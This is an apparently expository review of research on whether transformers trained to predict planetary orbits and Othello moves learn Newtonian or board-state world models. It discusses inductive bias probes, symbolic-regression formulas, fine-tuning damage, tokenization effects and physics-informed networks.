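In the orbital test, the state consists of six numbers, which for one planet and its star would be two for relative position, two for relative velocity and two for the masses. Vafa and colleagues created 100 datasets of 100 examples each, with a weighted sum of the six numbers as the output. To choose the weights, they drew 50 random sets and kept the one for which differences between outputs best followed differences between states. They then picked 100 sequences and took one random moment from each.

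This gave 100 fine-tuned copies of the network, which all made predictions for the same new inputs. Vafa and colleagues sorted 2,000 of these inputs into 20 groups and compared the predictions for pairs of inputs. They plotted the distances between predictions, so 0 means that two inputs always received the same prediction.

The points did not follow the 45-degree line for either kind of oracle, and the paper reports that the network has a poor inductive bias towards simple functions of the Newtonian state. It made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and its predictions differed between orbits whose states were very similar, much like network C in the switch example.

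Some mismatch may have been unavoidable, because the state given to the oracle includes the planet's mass, which can't be inferred from the planet's path. The size of this effect depends on how strongly the mass influenced the outputs. The probe is also specific to the quantities in Newton's equations. A weighted sum of positions and velocities is a complicated function of an ellipse's size, flattening and orientation, so a network that represented orbits as Kepler did could have nearly all the information it needed and still extrapolate differently from the oracle.

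### Force vectors in our own solar system

The force tests are easier to interpret because Newton's law directly gives the quantity the network has to predict. In the first test, Vafa and colleagues used the orbits of the solar system's eight planets, treating each planet and the sun as a separate system. They gave the network the direction and size of the true force at a random 1 per cent of the positions, or about ten per planet in a sequence of 1,000. They fine-tuned the network on these examples for 10,000 steps, tried several learning rates and kept the version with the lowest error on held-out examples. Then they used it to predict the forces at all the other positions.

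The transformer predicted the forces poorly, while the oracle predicted them well with a very simple method. For each new moment, the oracle found the two labelled moments with the most similar true states and based its prediction on their forces. A small number of labels was therefore enough for a learner that compared moments by their state.

The hidden mass of the planet cannot explain this failure. Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces in each sequence so that the strongest had length 1. Both masses then cancel, and the length that remains is

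(closest distance / current distance)²

where the closest distance is the smallest one in the sequence. The network could in principle get this from the orbit alone.

The scaling also makes the task much easier than predicting gravity in general. Most of the planets have nearly circular orbits, so the strength of the force on them hardly changes. The weakest force on the Earth over a year is 93 per cent of the strongest, and the figure is at least 80 per cent for every planet except Mars (69 per cent) and Mercury (43 per cent). An arrow of length 1 pointing from the planet to the sun would therefore be close to the right answer for most of the data. Since the sun is always at the origin, the planet's latest position gives the direction. This rule doesn't involve the inverse-square law, so poor predictions here suggest that fine-tuning failed to produce even a rule much simpler than Newton's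 law.

### Force magnitudes and five formulas

The test of force magnitudes was larger and did involve the masses. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10,000 new systems of one planet and one star, using 9,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. They trained the network to output only the magnitude of the force, without scaling.

They made the test easier in two ways. First, they added two labelled moments from each test system to the training data. Within one system the masses stay the same, so the force changes only with distance, and one label is enough to work out all the others. For example, if the force is 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ at 10 AU, it must be a quarter of that, or 5.0 × 10⁻⁷, at 20 AU, whatever the masses are. Second, they tested the network only on the 5,000 moments whose states were most similar to states in the training data.

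Vafa and colleagues then used symbolic regression to look for a formula behind the predictions. The search program, PySR, received the true masses m₁ and m₂, the true distance r and the network's predicted force. It could build formulas of up to 20 parts from addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and inverses. Newton's law needs about ten parts, well under the limit. They ran the search on five random samples of 1,000 points each, which they call galaxies, and kept the best result of three attempts for each sample.

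| Sample | Formula for the predicted force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these could be a law of gravity. No formula contains both masses and the distance, and three of the five leave out the distance, so they give a planet the same force everywhere on its orbit. The formula for galaxy 4 is a sine wave, so the force alternates between attraction and repulsion as the planet moves away. The large constant in it has no special meaning, because a sine repeats every 2π and 5.2 would have the same effect as 8,569.2.

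The formulas for galaxies 2, 3 and 5 also give forces that vary very little. The inner cosine or sine lies between −1 and 1, and the cosine of such a number lies between 0.54 and 1, so the strongest possible force is less than twice the weakest. But in the simulated systems, the heaviest planets can have 10,000 times the mass of the lightest, and the inverse-square law alone changes the force by a factor of almost 20,000 between 0.3 and 42 AU.

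The same search recovered m₁m₂/r² from the oracle's predictions for all five samples. But the oracle again worked by finding the two most similar labelled moments, so it did not contain the law either. Recovering the correct formula in this test is therefore evidence only that a model's outputs are accurate.

The five different formulas came from galaxies that, according to the paper's appendix, are random samples of points from the same test set, so physical differences between galaxies can't explain why the formulas differ. If the fine-tuned network's outputs had closely followed any short formula, the search should have found roughly the same one each time. The changing results suggest that no short formula fitted well, and that small differences between the samples decided which of many poor candidates came out best.

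Vafa and colleagues also gave three large language models a smaller version of the force task, mostly with poor results.

### Two bodies of similar mass

In the main experiment, a planet's own mass barely affects the data. To see whether this caused the failure, the researchers trained another transformer on ten million two-body systems. Both masses came from the same range, between 0.0001 and 0.01 of the sun's mass, and the coordinates were relative to the centre of mass, the point around which both bodies move.

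Here the paths of the two bodies are enough to determine their masses. Each body's distance from the balance point is inversely proportional to its mass, so a body that is always three times as far from that point as the other has a third of the other's mass. The size and period of the orbit give the total mass, as in the previous section, and the ratio and total together determine m₁ and m₂ separately.

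The researchers also used an easier version of the inductive bias probe. In the original, the network had to extrapolate to sequences that were not in the fine-tuning data. In the easier version, it received two labelled points from each sequence and had to predict the rest of that sequence, which should help with quantities that stay constant, such as the masses.

The results hardly changed. The points on the calibration plot were again away from the 45-degree line, and symbolic regression on the predicted force magnitudes gave

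F ∝ m₁ / exp(r)

This formula looks more like a physical law than the earlier ones, since the force grows with one of the masses and falls with distance. But it still leaves out the other mass, and the force it gives falls with distance at the wrong rate. Between r = 1 and r = 2, Newton's force drops to 25 per cent of its initial value and this one to 37 per cent. By r = 10, Newton's force is a hundredth of its value at r = 1, while this one is less than an eight-thousandth.

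The two-body variant rules out one explanation for the failure but may have introduced another. Bodies this light attract each other weakly and move slowly. Two bodies of 0.005 solar masses each, 20 AU apart, take almost 900 years to complete an orbit. If the intervals were as wide as in the main experiment, each body would take more than ten weeks to cross one, and a sequence with weekly steps would mostly repeat the same tokens. In principle the data determine the masses, but they would be hard to infer from such sequences.

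### How far the conclusion goes

Vafa and colleagues conclude from the five formulas that "the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs different laws for each sample". The words "as if" limit the claim to how the network behaves after fine-tuning. They apply the same limit in the abstract, where they write that their models "behave as if they develop task-specific heuristics that fail to generalize". One sentence in the July 2025 version makes the stronger claim that the network "recovered piecemeal heuristics rather than a compact world model".

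The experiments support the weaker wording. They show that this network, fine-tuned in this way, did not extrapolate from the Newtonian state and did not produce Newton's forces, even in tests that a very simple oracle passed. They do not identify what the network used to predict the orbits. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only compare a network with a world model specified in advance, and for orbits they specified Newton's. A network that had learned Kepler's ellipses could have failed the same tests.

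Another possibility is that the network did contain something like a force but lost it during fine-tuning. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue this in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, after repeating the orbital experiment.

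## What fine-tuning tests can and cannot show

A network that had learned Newton's law could still predict forces inaccurately after fine-tuning. The orbit data might lack information it needs to calculate the forces, or fine-tuning might destroy what it had learned. Inaccurate predictions are evidence that the network never learned the law only to the extent that we can rule out explanations like these.

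### The planet's missing mass

The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, which can't be inferred from its path. This doesn't explain the model's inaccurate force vectors for our solar system, because Vafa and colleagues had scaled the forces to remove the masses of both the planet and the sun.

The force magnitudes are a harder case because the researchers kept the masses in them. The two labelled moments from each test system make up for this only if the learner can look them up. The oracle can, since it searches all the labelled examples each time it makes a prediction. The transformer never receives a force as input, so to benefit it would have to store something about each of the 1,000 test systems in its parameters. It would have to learn this from 2,000 labels among about nine million, assuming every position in the 9,000 training systems had a label. This difference makes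 the two labels much less helpful to the transformer than they look, and the paper does not discuss it.

There is a stronger reply that Vafa and colleagues do not make. Suppose that a network has learned Newton's law and can infer the star's mass from the orbit, but not the planet's. Training on squared error then favours using the average planet mass, which in these simulations is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ solar masses. The predictions would follow

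F = (1.1 × 10⁻⁴) G m₂ / r²

where m₂ is the star's mass, and the symbolic regression should have returned m₂/r². None of the five published formulas looks like this. A hidden planet mass would explain why m₁ is missing from a formula, but not why the force fails to fall with distance.

The formulas are odd enough to suggest a simpler failure, in which the outputs followed no clear pattern. If m₁ is the planet's mass, it is at most a thousandth of the sun's, so the formula for galaxy 2, cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), varies by only a few millionths. The formula for galaxy 3 contains 0.48/m₁, which ranges from 480 to 4.8 million, so the sine in that formula oscillates hundreds of thousands of times across the range of planet masses.

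One possible cause is that some of the forces are very small numbers. In one of the paper's examples, the force on a planet 27 AU from its star is about 0.00003. If the network trained directly on such numbers, an output error of 0.001 would be more than thirty times the force. The paper doesn't mention rescaling the magnitudes by a common factor, but this explanation is still a guess. It would not apply to the solar-system test, where the strongest force in each sequence had magnitude 1.

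The variant with two bodies of similar mass is inconclusive because its bodies move so slowly that their masses would be hard to infer in practice.

The planet's mass is also one of the six numbers in the state that the inductive bias probe uses, but it probably had little effect on the probe's outputs. Those outputs were weighted sums of the six numbers, with weights of around 1, and positions run to tens of AU, while the planet's mass is at most 0.001. If the researchers first rescaled the six numbers to a similar spread, which the paper does not mention, the mass would account for about a sixth of the variation in the outputs.

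### What the oracle receives

The oracle gets the positions, velocities and masses as exact numbers, while the transformer has to infer them from tokens. A planet 21 AU from a star like the sun moves less than two intervals a week, so its last two positions give only a rough estimate of its velocity, and the network has to combine many positions. A fairer baseline would estimate the state from the same tokens and extrapolate from that. The oracle still shows that the labels are sufficient for a learner that has the right state.

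This objection does little to excuse the bad force arrows, because the planet's two latest tokens are enough to give their direction.

However, Liu and colleagues found that a linear map poorly recovers the true coordinates from the lists of numbers that represent tokens in the trained network. Points on a circle broke up into four separate clouds. A weighted sum of x and y is about the simplest function an oracle could learn, but the transformer has to map thousands of tokens to coordinate values before it can compute one. Its later layers can do some of this mapping, and the near-perfect predictions suggest that they do.

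The network's small size is another possible explanation for its failure. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, a newsletter commentary that mostly accepts the result, notes that the largest language models have roughly ten thousand times as many parameters and that one of them might succeed. The main orbital experiment used only one size of network, so it cannot show whether a larger one would. For the same reason, it does not support the commentary's conclusion that AI models are "inherently ill-equipped" to form a consistent set of laws.

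### Damage from fine-tuning

Internò and colleagues argue that the pretrained network did represent the force and that fine-tuning overwrote it. Their method, PhyIP, instead freezes the network's parameters, records the activations at one layer, and fits a linear probe that uses them to predict a physical quantity one time step ahead. The probe must use the same weights at every time step. They then test the probe outside the training range and run symbolic regression on its output.

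To justify this, they derive a limit on the probe's error:

probe error ≤ C₁ε + C₂K² Var(x) + a small term for the length of the time step

Here C₁ and C₂ are constants, ε is the network's prediction error, K measures how sharply the quantity curves as the state changes, and Var(x) is the spread of the states. A good predictor should therefore allow a good linear readout of any quantity that doesn't curve much. This is little help with gravity, because 1/r² curves sharply near the star. The derivation also assumes a network that outputs a change in the state, but Vafa and colleagues' transformer outputs token probabilities.

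Internò and colleagues first applied the method to networks that predict simulated flows of gas, with the total internal energy as the target. For a turbulent layer and the envelope of a red supergiant star, the best networks predicted the flow fairly well, and the probe's average errors were 37 and 18 per cent. Symbolic regression for the turbulent layer gave E ≈ 1.48P, close to the true 1.5P, where P is the pressure. (Pressure was one of the inputs, so this shows that the network retained it, not that it discovered a law.)

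None of the networks predicted a supernova well, and the probe's error on it was 140 per cent. Fine-tuning a whole network cut the error to 18 per cent, which would have given the false impression that the network had learned to model the explosion before fine-tuning. In the other two flows, full fine-tuning did only slightly worse than the probe, with errors of 41 and 21 per cent, so it does not always do serious damage.

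The orbital results were much more dramatic. Internò and colleagues tested a transformer the same size as the original on the force vectors in 50 sets of orbits outside the training range.

| Method | Average error | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 24.5% | 0.91 |
| Linear probe on the raw inputs | 65.2% | 0.45 |
| Small neural network as the probe | 22.5% | 0.88 |
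| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 45.3% | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 81.5% | 0.05 |

The force was easiest to read at the tenth of the network's twelve blocks. Fine-tuning changed the parameters in the first five blocks by less than 2 per cent but those in the deeper blocks by about 10 per cent, and the deeper blocks' activations ended up very different from the originals. Among the neurons that changed most, the best correlation with the planet's speed or distance fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass stayed the same. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of the sun. They conclude that the network lost the variables it needed for an inverse-square law.

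That conclusion is too strong, because a fall of 0.15 in a correlation weakens the network's record of distance without erasing it. The data can't be the full explanation either, since Vafa and colleagues obtained their five formulas by fine-tuning on 9,000 systems with stars of many different masses.

The comparison between the two methods also looks uneven. The paper lists 10,000 training items for the linear probe, whereas the original solar-system test had about 80 labelled forces in all. It gives a fine-tuning learning rate of 0.001, five times the rate that worked best for Vafa and colleagues and twice the highest they tried. Both differences would favour the probe. Fine-tuning the last layer leaves the tenth block intact, yet the correlation was still only 0.65, so damage to that block can't explain the shortfall.

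The formulas that Internò and colleagues recovered from the probe are weaker evidence than the correlation of 0.91. The simplest is

F ≈ 1 / (1/r + 1.16)

which gives 0.46 at a distance of 1 and 0.79 at a distance of 10, so the force grows as the planet moves away. The best formula does contain an inverse-square term, 0.1/r², but adds a sine term to it. At a distance of 10, the inverse-square term is only 0.001, and a sine can be a thousand times larger. None of the formulas includes the planet's mass. On the real solar system, the probe did well for most planets, but its correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and its average error for Uranus was about 70 per cent.

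The replication gives good reason to think that the frozen network contained more information about forces than the fine-tuned one output, but it doesn't show that the network used a force to predict orbits. Around a given star, the force depends only on the planet's position, so a network that calculated ellipses would already have most of the information the probe needs to recover the force.

The objection also leaves part of the original claim intact. Vafa and colleagues set out to test the whole learning procedure, including fine-tuning. If fine-tuning erases a force that the frozen network encoded, the procedure still lacks the right inductive bias, and anyone who uses it will still get inaccurate forces.

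### Two domains with no hidden state

In the other two domains that Vafa and colleagues tested, the moves determine the state completely, so there is no equivalent of the hidden mass. There they also fine-tuned untrained networks, to show how much of a score comes from pretraining and how much from the network's design. They do not report this control for orbits.

The simpler domain is a line with two to five positions. A marker starts at one end, and each token moves it left, moves it right or leaves it in place. On five positions, the pretrained transformer always chose legal moves but scored 0.483 for respecting the state (R-IB) and 0.677 for distinguishing it (D-IB), where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An LSTM, an older design that processes inputs one at a time, scored 0.782 and 0.921. A network can therefore score well on the probe after fine-tuning on only 100 examples, so the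 transformer's low scores are not an inevitable result of the method.

Othello is played on a board of 64 squares. A player places a tile to trap a straight run of the opponent's tiles, which then change colour. Vafa and colleagues pretrained networks on 20 million games, written as lists of moves, and the transformer's top choice of move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. For the probe, they gave every board a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled sequences of moves. In a separate transfer test, called Majority Tiles, they fine-tuned the network to predict after each move which colour had more tiles.

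| Othello transformer | Untrained | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting state (R-IB) | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Distinguishing state (D-IB) | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Accuracy on Majority Tiles | 0.754 | 0.956 |

Pretraining clearly taught the network something about the board, since its errors on Majority Tiles fell from about 25 per cent to 4 per cent. Yet one probe score stayed the same and the other got worse.

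A nearly correct representation of the board helps a network find the majority colour, but it doesn't help in the probe. If the network represents two tiles in the wrong colour, it will usually still get the majority right. In the probe, two boards that differ by a single tile have unrelated labels. A network that treats similar boards alike will therefore do well at counting tiles, but it will also give the same answer to many boards that the probe counts as different, which lowers its D-IB. The paper does not offer this explanation, but it fits all three rows of the table.

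The untrained transformer's scores also need explaining, because it had never seen a game before fine-tuning. The probe used 210 openings made of the same ten moves in different orders, so a network could not distinguish complete openings by the moves they contained. But the test also included the unfinished parts of these openings, which often contain different moves. The untrained transformer may have been largely insensitive to order. It would then tend to give the same answer whenever the moves were the same, and the same moves often lead to the same board. An untrained recurrent network, which is much more sensitive to order, had an R-IB of only 0.228. This explanation is a conjecture, but if it is right, the untrained transformer's score has little to do with Othello.

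Vafa and colleagues claim that networks with better probe scores also transfer better. They combine the scores into a ratio, R-IB / (1 − D-IB), where higher is better, and correlate it with accuracy on Majority Tiles and two similar tasks. They publish the correlations without their signs, as 0.477, 0.653 and 0.960. Recalculating them from the published scores of all ten networks (five designs, each untrained and pretrained) gives almost exactly these sizes, but all three correlations are negative, which means that networks with better ratios tended to transfer worse.

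The untrained recurrent network has a large influence on this result because its D-IB of 0.990 gives it a ratio about five times as high as any other network's. Without that network, the correlations are still negative, at roughly −0.4 to −0.6. The appendix describes the ratio as R-IB / D-IB instead, but that version doesn't reproduce the published figures. So the Othello results don't support using the probe to predict how well a network will transfer.

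The probe scores bear on the claim that fine-tuning destroys what a network has learned. If the damage built up gradually, the scores should get worse with more fine-tuning. Between 50 and 500 steps, the pretrained transformer's R-IB went from 0.712 to 0.714 and its D-IB from 0.619 to 0.629. Any serious damage must therefore have happened in the first few dozen steps or be of a kind these scores don't detect.

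### Grouping states by their legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks merge states that allow the same next moves. A network doesn't need to distinguish such states to predict legal moves. For example, a row of an Othello board might begin with an empty square, followed by white, white and black tiles. Black can play on the empty square and trap two white tiles. If the second white tile were black instead, the move would still be legal but would trap only one. Within this row, the colour of that tile doesn't affect where Black can play, but it does affect which colour has more tiles.

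To look for this pattern, they fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. In their example, the predicted board has several tiles wrong but allows exactly the same legal moves as the true board. This happened often across the test games.

Vafa and colleagues also split D-IB in two. The transformer scored 0.458 on pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 on pairs with different legal moves. On the five-position line, where the three middle positions all allow the same moves, the scores were 0.626 and 0.710. The other four designs showed the same pattern in both domains, and they report that every gap was statistically significant.

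The tendency is only partial, since a network that grouped states purely by their legal moves would score 0 on the first part and 1 on the second. A simpler explanation is that states with the same legal moves are also more alike in other ways. On the five-position line, two different positions are on average 1.3 steps apart if they have the same legal moves and 2.3 steps apart if they don't. A network that treats nearby positions alike would therefore produce the same kind of gap without using legal moves at all. Vafa and colleagues do not report the split for untrained networks or compare pairs that are equally far apart. Either would help distinguish the two explanations.

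For orbits, the equivalent would be to treat solar systems as the same when they differ only in the mass of a light planet. Training a network to predict positions does not reward it for distinguishing these systems.

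## Changing the training set-up so that a law appears

Training a network to predict positions does not reward it for representing forces, but it might still come to represent them if the training set-up made that the easiest way to predict well. Liu and colleagues looked for such a set-up. They kept the transformer and the task of predicting a planet's next position, but changed how the network receives positions, how it learns to cope with errors in them, and how many past positions it can use.

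After all three changes, linear probes could recover the gravitational force from the network's activations almost perfectly. When the network could use a long history, it predicted orbits more accurately, but the probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well.

### Neighbouring intervals as unrelated tokens

The original network had to learn from the orbits which intervals are neighbours, because the 768 numbers that represent each interval start out random. To see how well it had done so, Liu and colleagues looked for a weighted sum of these numbers that matched each interval's position. The best match had an R² of only about 0.86, for x and for y. The positions run from −50 to 50 AU, so with 14 per cent of the variation unexplained, the typical error is about 11 AU, which is more than Saturn's distance from the sun. (This score counts all intervals equally,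 including those near the edge that planets seldom visit, so the match may be better where most of the planets are.)

They then trained much smaller transformers on a simpler problem to find out when a good map of positions forms. The data were sine waves, which describe a point swinging back and forth along a line. The researchers varied the number of training tokens, D, and the number of intervals, V, which is the vocabulary size. The unexplained share of the variation closely followed the formula

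1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the data cuts the unexplained share by a little more than half, while doubling the number of intervals makes it 2.5 times as large. A network with twice as many intervals therefore needs about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Giving each interval a longer list of numbers hardly helped, and the map stopped improving at about eight numbers per interval.

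The formula fits these small experiments but not the large network. For 7,000 intervals and 20 billion tokens, it gives an unexplained share of about 10⁻⁷, but the measured share was 0.14. Liu and colleagues saw the improvement slow markedly when they trained with 7,000 intervals on up to 100 million tokens, so a shortage of data can't fully explain the discrepancy. Perhaps a better map no longer reduces the training loss once the transformer's later layers can compensate for a disorderly one.

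For the same reason, Liu and colleagues go too far when they call the poor map a "deal breaker". They argue that a network can't compute the force without accurate distances. But they measured only the numbers that enter the first layer, and they acknowledge that the network might store positions in a non-linear form. In Internò and colleagues' replication, a probe on a deeper layer of a transformer of the same size produced forces that correlated at 0.91 with the true ones.

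Using fewer intervals is the most effective way to improve the map. In the sine-wave experiments, a vocabulary of 128 tokens did far better than one of 7,000. But dividing a solar system 100 AU across into 128 intervals would make each one 0.78 AU wide, which is too coarse to follow the Earth around the sun, so the alternative is to do without tokens.

### Continuous coordinates and noisy histories

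If a network receives x and y as ordinary numbers, nearby positions have similar inputs from the start, so the network doesn't have to learn a map. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues attributed the worse results with numbers to the way errors build up.

They simulated orbits around a fixed sun, with GM = 1 and positions recorded every 0.2 time units. The semi-major axes ranged from 0.5 to 2 and the eccentricities from 0 to 0.8. Each path had 100 positions, enough for at least one full orbit. In the test, the network received the first 50 positions and generated the other 50, with each prediction becoming part of the input for the next.

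During training, the past positions are always exact. When the network generates an orbit, it uses its own predictions as inputs, so a small error produces an input slightly unlike any in the training data, which makes the next prediction a little worse, and the errors accumulate. Continuous outputs also have no upper limit. The predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Tokens offer some protection because each represents an interval of positions, so choosing one removes errors smaller than the interval, and no token represents a position outside the allowed range.

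The remedy was to train the network on inexact histories. The researchers added random noise to the past positions but kept the true next position as the target:

L = Σ | **r**ᵢ₊₁ − f(**r**ᵢ + σ**ε**ᵢ, …, **r**₀ + σ**ε**₀) |²

Here L is the error that training reduces, f is the network, each **ε** is a random vector drawn from a normal distribution, and σ sets the size of the noise. The network thus learns to return to the true orbit from noisy past positions. The best value was σ = 0.1. Errors still built up with less noise, and more noise hid the orbit. Even 0.1 is large compared with the distance a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves per step, which is 0.2.

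Continuous coordinates with the best noise level gave more accurate orbits than tokens with the best vocabulary size, for every amount of training data. Without noise, continuous coordinates could do worse than tokens when there was plenty of data. This would explain why Vafa and colleagues, who had plenty of data, preferred tokens.

### Two positions or a hundred

Newton's law is second-order, meaning that it determines a planet's acceleration, so if GM is known and the time step is short, the last two positions are enough to calculate the next one, as in the earlier worked example. A transformer normally has access to a much longer history, so Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths (the number of past positions available for each prediction).

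They fitted linear probes to the activations at many points inside each network and reported the best result for each quantity. For Newton's approach, they probed for the size of the force and its x and y components. For Kepler's, they probed for the lengths of the ellipse's two semi-axes and for the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points from the sun towards the planet's closest approach and has a length equal to the eccentricity when GM = 1.

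| Context length | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Between these lengths, the change was steady. As the context grew, the probes read the ellipse better and the force worse. (One caption in the paper has this the wrong way round.)

The longer context also gave more accurate orbits. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, and a rough calculation supports them. Suppose each coordinate of the last two positions has an error of about 0.1. Extending the line through them to the next position then gives a typical error of 0.22 in each coordinate. Gravity at radius 1 shifts the planet by only 0.04 per step, much less than that error. A network that fits an ellipse to a hundred positions can average out most of the noise.

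The score of 0.999 is less surprising than it looks. Rearranging the one-step rule from the worked example gives

acceleration ≈ (next − 2 × now + before) / 0.04

where "before", "now" and "next" are three successive positions. This is a weighted sum, so if a layer contains the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next, a linear probe can recover both components of the force from it, whatever method the network used to make the prediction. (The size of the force is not a weighted sum of positions, so its high score needs another explanation.)

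The score also doesn't show that the network found the inverse-square rule. GM is always 1 in these data, so the pull depends only on the planet's position. The network could have learned the pull at each position in the region the data cover, without learning a formula that also works outside it.

The simulated planets' distances from the sun range from 0.1 to 3.6, so the strongest pull is about 1,300 times the weakest. Because R² is based on squared errors, a few moments near the sun may determine most of the score. Farther out, the long-context network might represent the force just as well as the short-context one.

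In those close passes, when the planet is at a distance of 0.1, the one-step rule would shift it by 4 units, although its orbit is only 1 unit long. A network that predicts such passes correctly must do more than calculate the force at the latest position and take one step, so "Newtonian" describes its method only approximately.

Liu and colleagues base their conclusion on linear probes alone, and they point out that probing requires a researcher to know in advance which quantities to look for. They did not repeat the fine-tuning tests that Vafa and colleagues' network failed, so nobody knows whether the network with a context of two would pass them. A probe may also read quantities that the network does not use. *The Objective Decides* (2026) tests whether a network uses conserved quantities such as energy by swapping part of the activations between two states.

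### How little gravity shows in one token

None of these papers asks how visible gravity is in the original tokens, but the figures for the experiment are enough to estimate it. In the one-step rule, gravity bends the path away from a straight line by GM/r² times the square of the time step. For a star like the sun, GM is 39.5 in units of AU and years, and a week is 0.0192 years. At 1 AU, the path therefore bends by

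39.5 × (0.0192)² ≈ 0.0145 AU

per weekly step. An interval is 100/7,000 ≈ 0.0143 AU wide, so the whole effect of gravity on one step is about one token. The next table extends the estimate to Jupiter's distance and to 21 AU, the middle of the range of simulated orbits.

| Distance from a star like the sun | Bend per weekly step | Bend per six-month step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 AU | 1 interval | one-step rule breaks down |
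| 5.2 AU (Jupiter) | 0.04 of an interval | 26 intervals |
| 21 AU | 0.002 of an interval | 1.6 intervals |

Rounding makes the small values even harder to detect. Estimating the bend takes three positions, and rounding each of them to an interval gives the estimate a typical error of about 0.7 of an interval. At 1 AU, the bend is only slightly larger than this error. At Jupiter's distance, it is almost twenty times smaller. Fewer than 2 per cent of the simulated planets have semi-major axes below 1 AU, and only about 12 per cent have them below Jupiter's. (The bend is up to five times larger around the heaviest stars in the data.)

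A longer history solves this problem because the bend grows with the square of the time between positions. Around a star like the sun, the bend reaches one interval wide at Jupiter's distance when positions are about five weeks apart, and at 21 AU when they are 21 weeks apart. Tokenizing weekly positions therefore gives an advantage to a network that combines many past positions, as a fitted ellipse does. In the simulations by Liu and colleagues, by contrast, the bend at radius 1 is 0.04, and no rounding hides it.

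Coarse tokens are still only part of the explanation, because half of the original sequences had six-month steps. In those, the bend is at least one interval for planets out to about 25 AU, and the one-step rule is accurate to a fraction of an interval from Jupiter's distance outwards. A network could therefore have used the local force in these sequences for nearly half of the planets. It would have needed at least three positions, because the stars have different masses and it would have had to work out GM from the bend.

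### Keeping the tokens and adding physics

Another approach keeps the tokens and the long history but gives the network something else to learn as well. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained transformers of about the original size on 100,000 simulated two-body systems, again with 7,000 intervals per coordinate. In one version, the network also had to output each body's angular momentum during training. The researchers calculated the correct values from velocities and masses that the network did not receive as input.

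For a planet, angular momentum is proportional to the rate at which the line from the sun sweeps out area, so this extra task trained the network on a quantity that is constant under Kepler's second law. That law holds for any force that points towards the sun, not only an inverse-square one. Learning it can help keep a network's predictions on a sensible orbit, but it doesn't favour Newton's formula over other formulas for a force towards the sun.

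After 32 observed moments, each network generated the next 128. Averaged over three training runs, the mean squared error of the planet's position was 1.08 square AU for the ordinary network and 0.14 for the network with the extra task. The first figure is very uncertain because the ordinary network's errors varied so much between runs. In a larger set of five runs, the network with the extra task did better every time.

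Christou and colleagues also tried building some geometry into the network. A network that predicted displacements relative to the star had an error of 0.20. Adding a small module that computes the next displacement from the bodies' separation and relative motion reduced the error to 0.063. The module is designed so that rotating the whole system rotates the displacement it proposes.

The networks still predicted forces poorly. The researchers fine-tuned each network on 25 labelled forces per orbit, for eight planets and two lengths of time step, and compared the predicted directions with the true ones, which simply point from the planet to its star. They used the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. The ordinary network averaged 0.34 and the best of nine versions averaged 0.54, which corresponds to an angle of about 57 degrees.

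The version that did best on force directions used displacements relative to the star and an extra training task, in which a small added network predicted how the transformer's activations for a body would change as the body moved. A different version predicted orbits best, which suggests that more accurate orbit predictions need not bring more accurate forces. The force results come from a single pretraining run per version, so the ranking may not hold up.

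Their training systems also made gravity's effect hard to see. The heavier body, which they call the star, has at most about a hundredth of the sun's mass, so at a separation of 1 AU the path bends by at most a fiftieth of an interval per short time step.

### Networks built around mechanics

Other researchers have put much more physics into the network. *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski, 2019) builds in the equations that link energy to motion. *Machine learning and serving of discrete field theories* (Qin, 2019) builds in the principle of least action. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) builds in two of Newton's three laws of motion.

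| Study | What the researchers supplied | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|
| Greydanus and colleagues | Positions, momenta and their rates of change; Hamilton's equations | One function that behaves like the total energy |
| Qin | Positions; the principle of least action, applied to pairs of successive positions | The function that the principle needs |
| Lemos and colleagues | Positions and accelerations of 31 bodies; Newton's second and third laws; forces that add | The force between two bodies, and the masses |

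Hamiltonian mechanics describes a system by its positions, q, its momenta, p (mass times velocity), and a single function H, usually the total energy. The motion follows from the slopes of H:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p  and  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

For a planet of mass 1, for example, H = p²/2 − GM/r. The slope of H in p is the velocity, and its slope in the direction of r gives a pull of GM/r² towards the sun. A Hamiltonian network outputs one number for H, instead of outputting the rates of change directly as an ordinary network would. A program then calculates the slopes of H, and training adjusts the network until they match the true rates of change. The equations guarantee that the network's own H stays constant along every path it predicts.

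Greydanus and colleagues tested this on two bodies of equal mass in nearly circular orbits. The Hamiltonian network's error on new data was about a tenth of an ordinary network's, and its error in the total energy was about 1,600 times smaller. After a single orbit, the ordinary network's path had completely diverged from the true one. Both networks did poorly with three bodies. The Hamiltonian network still kept the energy much steadier, but its error on new data was no lower than the ordinary network's.

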